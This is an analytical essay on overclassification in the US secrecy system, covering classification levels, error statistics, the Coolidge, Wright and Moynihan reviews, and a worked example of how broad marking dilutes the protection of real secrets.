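# Overclassification and the loss of legitimacy of secrecy rules

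## How classification works and what counts as overclassification

Classification is the official marking of information as secret on national security grounds, with legal limits on who may see it. Overclassification means marking information secret unnecessarily, at too high a level, or for too long. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a Brennan Center study, Goitein and Shapiro (2011) trace the modern American system to an executive order Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940. They write that every government study of the question since then has reported widespread overclassification.

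Most complaints about overclassification concern money, misconduct that officials hide, or agencies that fail to share information. Since 1956, official reviewers have also made the less obvious complaint that classifying too much weakens the protection of real secrets, because the people who have to keep them stop taking the rules seriously. If that is true, the problem could also affect rules outside government classification, such as the restrictions that governments and companies now place on AI models and research.

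### Levels, clearances and who decides

Presidents have written most American secrecy rules themselves, by executive order. The current rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still the governing order when the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) appeared. (The office sits within the National Archives and inspects how agencies handle secrets.) An official may classify a piece of information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, if it falls into one of eight categories such as military plans, intelligence sources or foreign relations, and if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The expected damage to national security sets the level:

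- Confidential: damage
- Secret: serious damage
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage

No one has defined the line between "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage. Under the order, officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, and must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which level applies. They may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment.

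To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is the government's decision that it can trust that person with information up to a given level, and a need to know means that the person's job requires this particular information. On paper, a Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to everything marked Top Secret. In *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter from a 1997 congressional study, the Moynihan Commission already doubted that agencies could enforce need-to-know once they had put their secrets on shared networks. For the most sensitive programmes, agencies add compartments with their own access lists.

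Very few people make the first decision that something is secret, which is called original classification. In fiscal 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 officials with that authority. These officials record their decisions in classification guides, and nearly everyone else with a clearance works from the guides or from documents already marked. An analyst who summarises a Secret cable in a new memo marks the memo Secret too. This is called derivative classification, and the analyst is not supposed to reconsider whether the cable deserved its label.

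Derivative classification also tends to lengthen secrecy. Every original decision needs an end date, normally no more than 25 years away, with exceptions for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A derivative classifier who draws on several sources must carry forward the longest period among them. One paragraph from a source with a 25-year limit therefore gives a whole memo a 25-year limit, even if everything else came from sources due for release in ten years.

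### Born-secret data and controlled unclassified information

Unlike information classified under the executive order, nuclear information is secret by default under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act covers information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information that fits this description is secret from its origin, without an official having to review it or describe the damage its release would cause, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". Its formal name is Restricted Data. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, covers information that relates mainly to the military use of atomic weapons and, despite its name, is still secret. Energy Department officials told the Moynihan Commission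 that 80 to 90 percent of their department's classification decisions were based on the Act. The Act's definition sets the scope of the rule, and the executive order's tie-breakers in favour of openness don't narrow it case by case.

Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not classified but still carries limits on handling and release, such as personal records, companies' proprietary data and files from police investigations. Agencies used to invent their own markings for such material. A 2010 executive order set out to replace these with one system, but progress has been slow. By the end of fiscal 2024, about half of the 82 agencies that the Information Security Oversight Office tracks had finished writing a policy, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish its own at the end of 2029. The category extends restrictions to many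 people who never handle classified material, and the Pentagon has sought to widen its effect. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes the most recent attempt, a proposal to exempt this information from disclosure.

### Three mistakes under one name

Overclassification includes classifying harmless information and choosing too high a level for information that does need protection. The Navy made the first mistake with a wartime report called "Shark Attacks on Human Beings", which stayed secret until 1958 even though it reprinted an article from a 1916 museum magazine. The second is hard to prove in any single case. The Moynihan Commission found that 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret. This could be because most secrets are of middling importance, or because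 busy officials choose the middle level by default.

The remaining mistake is to keep information secret after the need for secrecy has passed. In 2010, as Goitein and Shapiro recount, the Defense Department refused to declassify 60-year-old papers on "Poodle Blanket", a plan for a possible conflict with the Soviets over West Berlin. More recently, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, called for agencies to release the 9/11 Commission's interviews with the president and vice president in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The interviews remain secret more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's own wishes.

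The right reform depends on whether officials are classifying information they shouldn't or keeping papers secret that should be released. A better classification guide can stop an official from classifying information about shark attacks, but someone still has to reread the papers that are already classified.

The *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2010) defines original classification, derivative classification and "Executive agency", but not over-classification. Secrecy News (2013), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), called the omission "a minor act of legislative malpractice". The Act's findings suggest that its sponsors were worried about information sharing, cost, public access and confusion over who may see what. None of the findings concerns whether people with clearances still respect the rules.

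The Act nonetheless ordered each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to carry out two evaluations by September 2016, looking for practices that contribute to "persistent misclassification". The inspectors general needed a definition of overclassification, so they asked the oversight office. According to FAS, the office answered that over-classification means designating information as classified when it does not meet the standards for classification. This definition is workable but narrow. It excludes a memo marked Top Secret that should only be Confidential, because the memo does meet the standards for classification at some level.

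The Defense Department's inspector general mostly checked procedure. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* reported that 70 percent of the documents in that review had discrepancies such as faulty markings, and that every email had an error. These error rates are weak evidence of overclassification, because a correctly marked memo can contain nothing worth hiding, and a memo that omits its list of sources can contain the name of a spy. The Information Security Oversight Office found errors in 34 percent of 161 documents in fiscal 2024, but that figure has the same limitation, since the most common error was a missing source list.

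Checking the judgement behind a classification decision is harder than checking procedure, because someone with the right expertise has to read the document and decide whether its release would do harm. FAS's *Inspector General Classification Reviews Due in September* (2013) pointed out that when the government's appeals panel overrules an agency, it is correcting an error of judgement, not procedure. The inspectors general had no plans to review classification judgements.

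Agencies' reviews of themselves have produced even less. In March 2025, an executive order from President Trump told agencies to report whether their policies led them to classify more than necessary. That June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2025) recommended eliminating none of its policies. The recommendation may be right, but the NRC had more reason than any other body to make it.

### How much is secret, and how much of it wrongly

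In 2017, the year of the last full count, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. That is more than 800 copies and summaries for each original decision. One careless line in a classification guide can therefore be repeated in many documents.

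The Information Security Oversight Office stopped publishing government-wide totals because the data agencies supplied were poor and inconsistent. In a letter on fiscal 2018, it described a reform of its data collection that would take several years, and it has published no new totals since. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single decision. In fiscal 2024, inspectors visited an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents and found that most of them were email replies and forwards. The 49 million figure is best read as an order of magnitude for how often people apply a marking, rather than as a count of secrets.

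People with experience disagree widely about how many of those markings are wrong. Goitein and Shapiro quote a Reagan-era National Security Council official who thought that only ten percent of classification protected legitimate secrets, and a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush who put overclassification at 50 percent. Those figures are impressions, but Goitein and Shapiro also cite a firmer one. When someone asks an agency to review particular records, the agency agrees 92 percent of the time that at least some of the material need not stay secret. This doesn't show how much material was wrongly classified, because people ask for records they expect to get, releasing one paragraph is enough to count, and a secret that has expired may have been legitimate when it was new.

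A 2006 audit comes closer to a real test. Over several years, agencies had withdrawn documents from the open shelves of the National Archives, saying they still contained secrets. Allen Weinstein, the Archivist of the United States, directed the oversight office to check, and its auditors judged whether each document in a sample of those withdrawn met the standard for classification. FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* reported that the withdrawal was clearly inappropriate for 24 percent of the sample and questionable for another 12 percent. William Leonard, then the office's director, was struck that trained classifiers with the latest guides available "got it clearly right only 64% of the time".

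The audit is good evidence that experts get a sizeable share of hard cases wrong, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of the 49 million markings was wrong. FAS went too far in treating it as representative of the whole government. The sample contained only old records that had already been public, where the case for secrecy is weakest, so the error rate could easily be higher than for new intelligence reports. It could also be lower than for everyday emails, because the reviewers applied their guides deliberately to each file, while an analyst marking an email at the end of the day does not.

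### Why officials err towards secrecy

Someone who leaves a paragraph unclassified may face sanctions and public blame if it turns out to matter, but almost certainly faces no consequences for marking a trivial paragraph Secret. Even someone who is 99 percent sure that a paragraph is harmless has a personal reason to mark it, because marking takes a few seconds and wrongly leaving it unmarked could end their career. People who follow the order's instruction to resolve doubt in favour of openness therefore act against their own interest.

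Goitein and Shapiro base their account on this imbalance. They also list other pressures to classify: a culture of secrecy in some agencies, the wish to hide misconduct or incompetence, the convenience of making policy with fewer people watching, and lack of time. They found essentially no incentive not to classify.

Under the rules, officials can face sanctions for classifying information improperly as well as for disclosing it, but Steven Aftergood, who wrote on secrecy for FAS, could find no case of anyone held accountable for abusing the authority to classify (*Overclassification*, 2014). He described a Marine Corps major's complaint about images of marines posing with corpses in Afghanistan, dozens of which the Corps had classified. The oversight office looked into the complaint but took no action, because its director was convinced that the Corps had acted mainly to keep troops safe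 and protect tactics. Leonard, by then out of office, thought this was a clear abuse. He compared the system unfavourably with the speed limit on Washington's Beltway, where a driver who goes fast enough does eventually get a ticket.

Some bias towards secrecy is defensible because officials can release an overclassified document later but cannot take back a disclosure. That argument works for a single document, and it would work for the whole system if officials reliably released such documents later. They often do not, and the person who overclassified a document does not have to correct the mistake.

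The 2010 Act made a small correction by letting agencies consider accurate classification when they give cash awards, and the Pentagon is now trying a larger one. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-assisted classification to begin within six months. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the department will use an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the single digital reference for all of the department's original classification decisions. In his memo, Feinberg blamed existing procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data and for slow releases that erode public trust. In an August notice, the Air Force complained of frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about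 140 million pages. The whole government reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time declassification staff in fiscal 2024, so that backlog alone would come to about 100,000 pages each.

Software might weaken the personal incentive to overclassify, since nobody fears for their career over a marking that the system proposed. But it could just as easily preserve the old bias, because the people who tune ACME will know that underclassifying gets them into more trouble than overclassifying. The system will also presumably depend on classification guides, which are often deficient. In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office found problems with eight of the nine guides it examined from the Commerce and State Departments and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence he thinks automation could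 reduce mislabelling, but could also release sensitive material by mistake, and faster. He added that an adversary might piece together a secret from many harmless-looking releases.

### Whether a rule is justified, and whether people believe it is

The discussion so far has been about whether secrecy is warranted, but the argument about obedience depends on what insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to restricted information, think of the rules. People perceive a rule as legitimate when they believe that it is justified and that they ought to obey it, apart from any penalty. An insider who locks up a document only for fear of losing their clearance is responding to deterrence, not to the rule's perceived legitimacy.

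A secrecy rule can be justified without seeming so, and the American system makes this likely in at least two situations. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts when the combination reveals something new, but an insider who sees only one of the facts will see no reason to protect it. Classified information also stays classified after an unauthorised disclosure, so a cleared employee may have to treat as secret information that has been published in a newspaper. This looks absurd to the employee, though there can be good reasons for it, such as to avoid confirming that a story is true.

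Overclassification can also go unnoticed. The Navy's shark report should not have been secret, but it cannot have reduced respect for the system among people who never heard of it. Overclassification can change behaviour only through what insiders notice or come to believe. An audit like that of 2006 cannot measure this, because its auditors examined documents and did not question the people who handle them.

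Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who were responsible for the largest breaches in the Defense Department's history, both said the information they released had been wrongly withheld from the public. FAS argued that the department's inspector general should have asked whether others in the department shared this perception and whether such claims were even partly true, but the inspector general's report addressed neither question.

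## The argument in official reviews from 1956 to 1997

The people who first argued that overclassification erodes respect for secrecy rules were trying to stop leaks. The military services had been quarrelling over their roles in the age of atomic missiles, and the quarrel kept appearing in the newspapers. In July 1956, the New York Times reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were studying a plan to cut the armed forces by 800,000 men. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Executive Classification of Information* (1973), this story was apparently what finally made Defense Secretary Charles Wilson act. He asked Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer and former assistant secretary of defense, to find ways of ending unauthorised disclosures, and gave him four retired senior officers to help.

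Wilson's instructions did not mention overclassification, but John Moss, a congressman whose subcommittee was then holding hearings on Pentagon secrecy, wrote to ask that the group look at it too. Reviewers were still quoting the group's findings forty years later.

### Overload and lost respect

The Committee on Classified Information (1956), usually called the Coolidge Committee, spoke to about fifty people in three months, including the civilian and military heads of the services, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and some journalists. It concluded that the Defense Department withheld too much information and also let too much leak.

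Its members noticed the same lopsided incentives that Goitein and Shapiro described in 2011, and they also identified other causes. Hundreds of thousands of people had to apply vague definitions of harm. Officials classified staff advice and other administrative papers that had no bearing on national security. They tightened or loosened the rules to suit the foreign policy of the moment, which confused people and reduced their confidence in the system. They also kept trying to hide things that the public could easily see, such as the look of a new aircraft that its maker had to roll out beside a public highway.

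The members thought all this marking harmed protection in two ways. The system had become so overloaded that real secrets no longer got proper protection, and many people in the department had developed "a casual attitude toward classified information". An officer with three safes full of Secret papers has less time for each paper, however seriously he takes the rules. Having fewer papers would ease that problem, but it would not necessarily change the attitude of people who no longer took the rules seriously.

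The committee explained the casual attitude by arguing that, in the United States, it is very difficult to enforce rules that people do not widely accept as "both necessary and reasonable". Its classic example was Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. The committee granted that this principle has less force in the military, but thought it still had a good deal of force away from combat.

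Secrecy rules often seemed neither necessary nor reasonable to officers. An infantryman under fire needs no persuading to take cover, but foreign agents work quietly, so a busy officer easily forgets that they exist and doesn't feel that the rules are necessary. When he sees that colleagues have classified much that they shouldn't have, he loses respect for the system, and the extra effort of following its rules seems unreasonable. On this account overclassification causes only part of the trouble, because officers who never see the enemy would have reason to cut corners even if every document were correctly classified.

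Prohibition is a loose comparison. It banned something millions of people enjoyed, whereas few officials want to leave a safe unlocked. It also applied to everyone, while people with clearances accept the rules as a condition of their jobs. And because the country repealed the ban, nobody found out whether drinkers would have respected a narrower one, which is the question that matters for classification.

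The committee did not survey staff or count violations, so its evidence for the casual attitude was its interviews and its members' interpretation of them. Some of its other findings fit the claim poorly. It found that careless breaches of the physical rules, such as those on locking safes, were "reasonably under control" in both the department and industry, although a casual attitude should show up there first. It also found that the vast majority of staff understood the need to protect war plans but were somewhat less careful with information less obviously tied to national security. Many staff thought that any paper without a classification stamp was fit for discussion, even one marked "For Official Use Only".

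So people still paid some attention to the classification stamp in 1956, and they could still recognise a war plan as an important secret. A defender of the committee could reply that these people were already judging the contents for themselves, as one would expect once the labels had stopped helping them. But the finding is evidence against the idea that contempt for trivial secrets had spread to important ones.

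### Leaks from the top and the demand for punishment

The committee worried much more about deliberate leaks than about carelessness, and it thought deliberate leaks were increasing. It had trouble identifying leakers because so many people had seen each document, but its members had a strong impression that they were civilians and officers of considerable rank who wanted to help their own service. That motive has little to do with overclassification. An air force general who gives a reporter a secret paper about missiles because he wants the missiles would have the same motive if every other document were classified correctly.

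The committee did see one direct link between needless secrecy and leaks. Everyone knew that the services disagreed, and trying to hide this created great pressure to leak. It therefore recommended letting authorised representatives describe their service's views in public, as long as they did not disparage the other services or reveal real secrets.

In 1973, the House Committee on Government Operations wrote that the Coolidge Committee had told Wilson that needless secrecy was undermining confidence in the classification system and leading to the leaks he wanted to stop. This made the link between overclassification and leaks sound stronger than it had in the original report. The Coolidge Committee traced leaks to rivalry between the services and to poor discipline, and it treated overclassification as one of several causes of poor discipline.

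Another cause, the members thought, was that the department had been too lenient and too slow with leakers. They recommended stern and prompt disciplinary action against leakers and against anyone, whatever their rank, who refused to accept a decision by the defense secretary. If investigators could not find the leaker, the members wanted the department to hold the commanding officer responsible. In the gravest cases, they wanted a grand jury to question the journalist about the source. These proposals take up as much of the committee's reasoning as the remarks about respect. Its members evidently saw no conflict between making the rules more reasonable and punishing people more harshly for breaking them.

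However, they proposed no penalty for overclassifying. Wilson adopted several of their recommendations in a new directive in July 1957. The directive mentioned discipline for overclassification, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone had used that provision. Vice Admiral John Hoskins, whom the Pentagon put in charge of declassification policy, told Moss's subcommittee that November that overclassifying weakened the whole security system. He said he had never known the military to court-martial anyone for it, and he feared that this was why the system was in such a mess.

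In the same years, a second body studied secrecy and made a similar recommendation without any argument about respect. Congress set up the Commission on Government Security in 1955, with six Republicans and six Democrats under Loyd Wright, a former president of the American Bar Association. The Wright Commission held no public hearings. It interviewed people across the country and sent detailed questions about classification to 15 departments and agencies. Its 807-page report, published in June 1957, was mostly about the loyalty of government employees and other security matters.

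The commission found that 1.5 million federal employees could classify documents. It estimated that 59 percent of the Defense Department's classified information was only Confidential, and recommended abolishing that level. It reasoned that overclassification slowed scientific and technological progress, and so deprived the country of the lead that comes from a free exchange of ideas. The New York Times printed the commission's summary, which gives this reason, beside Walz's (1957) article, *Security Report Urges Revamping of U.S. Program*.

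To deter leaks, Wright's commission proposed making it a crime for anyone, including people outside government, to knowingly disclose Secret or Top Secret information without permission. The penalty would be up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Newspapers across the country attacked the idea. James Reston of the New York Times pointed out that it would have led to the prosecution of the reporter who published secret documents about the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s. When Moss asked Wright for examples of journalists who had stolen classified documents, Wright gave no names. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led the next such commission, later judged that the proposals had never received serious consideration.

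The Wright Commission's plan for fewer secrets and harsher penalties shows that someone can favour narrower secrecy purely for the sake of science and deterrence. The plan also ran into the problem that the Coolidge Committee had described, because the journalists whom the new rule would have bound thought it unreasonable and said so before Congress could pass it.

### Secrets that will not keep

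The Coolidge Committee also advised the Pentagon to stop classifying information that it could not keep secret. This covered facts that too many people knew, the appearance of weapons already in view, and most information that was already public. The members admitted that their advice might give an enemy some help, but thought it would only save him time and effort. The usual complaint was about harmless secrets, but this argument also applies to facts that are useful to an enemy. If the Pentagon classifies such a fact and cannot keep it secret, everyone bound by the rule can see it fail.

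The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, took this idea much further. Its Task Force on Secrecy, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, included Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. The members guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and said that nobody should count on keeping vital information secret for more than one year. Rivals discover the same information independently or steal it. The Soviet Union had quickly learned of the wartime work on the atomic bomb, and Britain and China had soon built hydrogen weapons despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy.

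The task force concluded that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could fall by perhaps as much as 90 percent if officials classified less of it and for shorter periods. Research and most early development would be open. Officials would mainly classify detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, normally for one to five years. Apart from protection, the members favored less secrecy because they thought that American microwave electronics and computing had leapt ahead after the government released wartime research in 1946, and that secrecy was making it hard for weapons laboratories to recruit the best scientists.

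The group's 90 percent figure applied only to technical information. For high-level military planning, the group wanted rigid protection, with very limited distribution and possibly longer time limits, because publishing such plans would not speed up any technology. Some members would have preferred complete openness, but the group agreed that this was impractical.

The task force expected that officials with fewer secrets to protect could enforce the rules more rigorously and give each decision more thought. This is the Coolidge Committee's point about overload, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the system. The task force also took the scale of leaks as a sign that American society had limited respect for secrecy laws and practices, and recommended a system "that can be both respected and enforced". But it had no measure of respect apart from the leaks, so its judgement is not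 separate evidence that low respect causes leaks.

The evidence for the numbers is also thin. The task force consulted officials, laboratory directors, admirals and eminent physicists, but it examined only a few cases of classification in detail and acknowledged that it had limited time and staff. The one-to-five-year lifetimes and the 90 percent cut are educated guesses by people who knew weapons research very well, and the task force didn't present them as more than that.

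Justice Potter Stewart gave the argument its best-known form a year later. In June 1971, he voted with the Supreme Court majority that refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. He reasoned that a system in which everything is secret protects nothing, because careless and cynical people will ignore it while others use it to protect or promote themselves. The usual short version, "when everything is secret, nothing is secret," is a paraphrase, as Moynihan acknowledged when he used it in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997).

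Stewart's remark adds the idea that a label loses its meaning through overuse, which the Coolidge Committee had only implied. Taken literally, the remark is an exaggeration, since the Pentagon staff of 1956 still guarded war plans despite handling many needless secrets. The case was about whether judges could stop a newspaper from publishing, not about how people with clearances behave.

### Secrecy as regulation

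In 1994 Congress set up the next statutory review, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, known as the Moynihan Commission. It told the commission to recommend ways to reduce the volume of classified information "and thereby to strengthen the protection of legitimately classified information" (quoted in Relyea 1998, *Managing Secrecy*, a study for the Congressional Research Service). Congress thus had the commission start from the assumption that less secrecy means better protection, and did not ask it to test that assumption.

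The commission's 12 members included Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican senator, John Podesta, a White House aide, and John Deutch, who was director of central intelligence for part of its term. They held 13 full meetings, heard from officials and industry representatives, and organised a public discussion at the National Archives. Their staff examined about 100 documents at the National Security Agency. All 12 members endorsed the final report in 1997. The agreement between a former intelligence chief and a secrecy critic like Moynihan is some evidence that the diagnosis was sound, though they may have agreed for different reasons.

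The commissioners' main new idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation. In *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan wrote that ordinary regulation tells citizens how to behave, while secrecy determines what they may know. The government has published its ordinary rules since 1935, and citizens have been able to challenge them in court since 1946. But citizens can't find out what the government is keeping secret, so nobody outside the system can object when it grows too large. Moynihan noted that officials had made about 400,000 Top Secret designations in 1995, and doubted that every one of those secrets could cause exceptionally grave damage if disclosed.

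In their report, the commissioners described three pillars of secrecy. Officials decide what to keep secret and protect it physically, they share it only with trustworthy people who need it, and they punish those who break the rules. When one pillar is weak, officials may rely more on the others. For example, if they think leakers go unpunished, they may classify more and vet people more strictly.

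The commissioners opened by quoting the Coolidge Committee on overload and the casual attitude, and they described leaks much as it had. In their *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, they wrote that officials of unquestioned loyalty now revealed classified information almost routinely to win policy disputes. They argued that leaks become more likely as secrecy expands, and that leaks from senior people make others respect the system less. "Secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall," they concluded. They also called for "zero tolerance" for leaks of information that truly needs protection, such as the identity of agents.

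The commissioners did not trust the executive branch to make this change alone. A new classification order had appeared almost every time the White House changed parties, and classifiers, too, can ignore rules that they don't expect to last. Some officials who disliked an order waited for the next one. Agencies had not fully carried out President Carter's declassification rules when President Reagan scaled them back. More than a year after President Clinton's 1995 order abolished a particular marking, nearly every National Security Agency intelligence report that the commission reviewed still carried it, because the agency was waiting to make several software changes at once.

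The commission therefore proposed a law under which officials could classify information only if they showed a need to protect it and weighed that need against the public benefit of releasing it. Classification would end after ten years unless the agency certified that the information still needed protection, and after 30 years unless release would do demonstrable harm. A national centre would coordinate declassification. The commissioners hoped that the law would give officials grounds for refusing to classify information and help supervisors question decisions to classify it.

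Moynihan and Helms introduced the bill in the Senate in May 1997, and two other members of the commission introduced it in the House. A Senate committee unanimously approved an amended version in the summer of 1998. That September, Clinton's national security adviser, Berger (1998), wrote that the requirement to weigh secrecy against the public interest "must be eliminated". He feared the requirement would encourage judges to intrude on the president's constitutional authority over secrets. He also thought the ten-year limit was unworkable because officials were properly classifying more than half of new secrets for longer.

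Lee Hamilton, one of the bill's House sponsors, replied that dropping the test would gut the bill. He declared secrecy reform dead for that Congress in a letter that Moynihan (1998) put on the record in *Government Secrecy Reform Act*. The Senate Intelligence Committee never took the bill up. In October 1999 Moynihan introduced a more modest bill, the *Public Interest Declassification Act of 1999*, and a version became law in December 2000. It created the Public Interest Declassification Board, which has no power to limit what officials classify. The commission's central proposal, a legal limit on secrecy with a duty to weigh the public interest, was never tried.

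### The argument in steps

None of the reviewers laid the argument out as a chain, and they did not all hold every part of it. Put together, their claims run as follows:

1. Officials mark much more information as secret than national security requires.
2. The more harmless material they mark, the less the mark tells insiders about what matters. This loss of meaning is dilution.
3. Insiders come to respect the rules less, so the perceived legitimacy of the whole secrecy regime falls.
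4. Insiders who respect the rules less handle secrets more carelessly and leak more, and they do this with core secrets (those whose disclosure would do serious harm) as well as trivial ones.
5. A narrower secrecy regime would therefore protect core secrets better.

Each review supports the claim that officials classify too much, though the reviewers disagreed about the extent. The evidence for the rest of the argument is weaker. Stewart asserted that overuse makes the label meaningless, and the Coolidge Committee inferred from interviews that respect for classification had fallen. The claim that lost respect causes carelessness and leaks rests on the reviewers' own experience, some striking anecdotes and a general belief about how Americans treat unreasonable rules.

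The argument is weakest in claiming that disrespect for trivial secrets spreads to core secrets. An insider who laughs at a classified personnel memo may still risk his life to protect an agent's name, and the Coolidge Committee's own remarks about war plans suggest that many people made this distinction. If they did, overclassification mostly reduces openness and wastes money, and the core secrets stay fairly safe.

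The conclusion also assumes that respect would return once officials classified less, which none of the reviewers showed. People who have spent twenty years in a system that classifies too much may keep their habits after it changes. It probably also matters which documents officials stop treating as secret. The Coolidge Committee thought that declassifying the huge backlog of papers from the Second World War would do little to protect current secrets, presumably because few people still handled those papers. If respect depends on what insiders see at work, officials would have to classify fewer new documents to restore it.

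Someone who rejects the claims about meaning and respect can still accept the conclusion because of overload. If officials classify less, guards and registry clerks can give each secret more attention, fewer people need clearances, and investigators have fewer suspects when something leaks. The Seitz task force relied mainly on this argument, which is safer because it requires no theory of what insiders believe. It also makes the argument about respect harder to test, because if a narrower regime leaked less, better concentration of effort could explain the entire improvement.

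The Moynihan Commission's remark about weak sanctions raises a more serious doubt, because it suggests that leaks could cause overclassification rather than result from it. Suppose that an agency never punishes leakers. Leaks multiply, and worried managers respond by classifying more documents, and at higher levels, to restrict who sees them. An outside reviewer would find heavy classification and many leaks in the same place, and could easily conclude that the first had caused the second. Cutting classification there would not address the real cause, and the remedy would be the kind of enforcement that Coolidge and Wright asked for.

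Both accounts can be true, as the Coolidge Committee's difficulty in finding leakers suggests. Investigators struggled because so many people had access to each document. A broad secrecy regime requires many cleared people, which makes each leaker harder to catch. Weak sanctions may therefore lead officials to classify more, which weakens sanctions further. Broad classification could then undermine deterrence even among insiders who have never thought about whether the rules are legitimate.

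## How a secrecy label loses its meaning

Broad classification can weaken protection even in an office where everyone is loyal and still respects the rules. Suppose a new registry clerk has an hour to check that the important papers in a room are where they should be, and every paper is marked Secret. She is willing to follow any rule, but the stamps don't help her decide which cabinet to open first. This is dilution, which can happen without cynicism, unlike the carelessness that Justice Stewart described.

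### A worked example

Suppose an office has 10,000 documents, 500 of which would do serious harm if they got out. The staff can handle 1,000 documents carefully, logging every reader, locking the papers up each night and checking on them regularly.

Under a narrow rule, officials mark 1,000 documents. They are good at this but not perfect, so they mark 475 of the 500 real secrets and miss 25. The staff can take care of everything with a mark on it, so they protect 475 real secrets. Under a broad rule, officials mark all 10,000 documents. They miss nothing, but the staff still have time for only 1,000, and because every document has the same stamp they choose at random. On average they protect a tenth of the real secrets, which is 50. A rule in between does better than the broad one but still much worse than the narrow one:

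| Rule | Documents marked | Real secrets among them | Chance that a marked document is a real secret | Real secrets protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,000 | 475 | 47.5% | 475 |
| Middling | 2,000 | 490 | 24.5% | 245 |
| Broad | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 50 |

Once officials mark more documents than the staff can handle, the number of real secrets protected is the staff's capacity multiplied by the share of marked documents that are real secrets. Marking another batch therefore helps only if it has a higher share of real secrets than the documents already marked. In the middle row, officials mark an extra 1,000 documents to catch 15 more secrets, which halves the protection of the other 475.

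The broad rule works as well as the narrow one only if the staff can handle 9,500 documents with care, nine and a half times as many as before. Governments do pay for more capacity. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) reports that the United States spent more than $16 billion on protecting classified information in 2015, $4.5 billion more than two years earlier. But officials can mark documents much faster than governments can hire guards and clerks. *An Excerpt from Matthew Connelly's The Declassification Engine* (Connelly, 2023) notes that officials once reported more than 95 million classification decisions in twelve months, or three every second. At that rate, they would mark every document in the imaginary office in under an hour.

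### Insiders who sort for themselves

The random choice is the least realistic part of the example. People who can tell a war plan from a trivial memo, as the Pentagon's staff could in 1956, would ignore the stamps, privately decide which papers seemed important, and spend their limited time protecting those.

Protection then depends on insiders' judgement. If they can pick out 80 percent of the real secrets, they protect 400 under the broad rule, far more than 50. But they have to pick out 95 percent to match the narrow rule.

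Private triage works less well when several people handle a document. If three people each independently recognise 80 percent of the real secrets, only about 51 percent of those secrets get careful handling from all three. The true figure would be higher, because people tend to recognise the same obvious secrets. But all three would treat a document alike if they could rely on its mark. Some people who handle secrets, such as clerks filing engineering drawings, also have no way to judge them.

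*Secrecy vs. Disclosure*, an internal CIA study from 1976 that the agency released in 2012, found that stamping papers Secret had become a reflex. Until about two years before the study, some offices did not own a Confidential stamp, and if an officer forgot to mark a paper, the secretary automatically marked it Secret. Because the agency used forms pre-printed "Secret When Filled In", even the time cards of employees who worked openly for the CIA were Secret.

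The author concluded that "bad secrets depreciate good secrets." Many people at the agency thought that the Secret label alone had lost much of its meaning. When material deserved ordinary Secret protection, some of them added handling restrictions or found a way to put it in a codeword compartment, which only people on a special access list could read. A directive prescribed five restrictive markings, but the agency's central reference computer recognised about 1,400 combinations in use among American agencies and their allies. The author thought that a Secret report from the agency's spy-running side, carrying the stricter restrictions, probably had better protection than the average Top Secret document.

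These people had rebuilt a narrow rule inside the broad one, and it worked to some extent. But they had no formal criteria for the extra markings and applied them unevenly, so analysts sometimes lacked information they needed. An earlier inspection had estimated that between 1,500 and 3,000 sensitive reports a year never reached the central reference service, where other analysts might have found them. The new markings also lost their meaning over time. One that officers used for highly sensitive operational messages reportedly suffered "considerable erosion".

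The study relied on interviews and reading and did not measure how carefully people handled papers. Its author blamed the extra markings partly on an executive order that allowed them too freely. Still, Souza and colleagues recount the same problem elsewhere. President Nixon complained that officials had overused "top secret" until it lost its value, and he wanted a new, more exclusive level above it.

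### Warnings and hospital alarms

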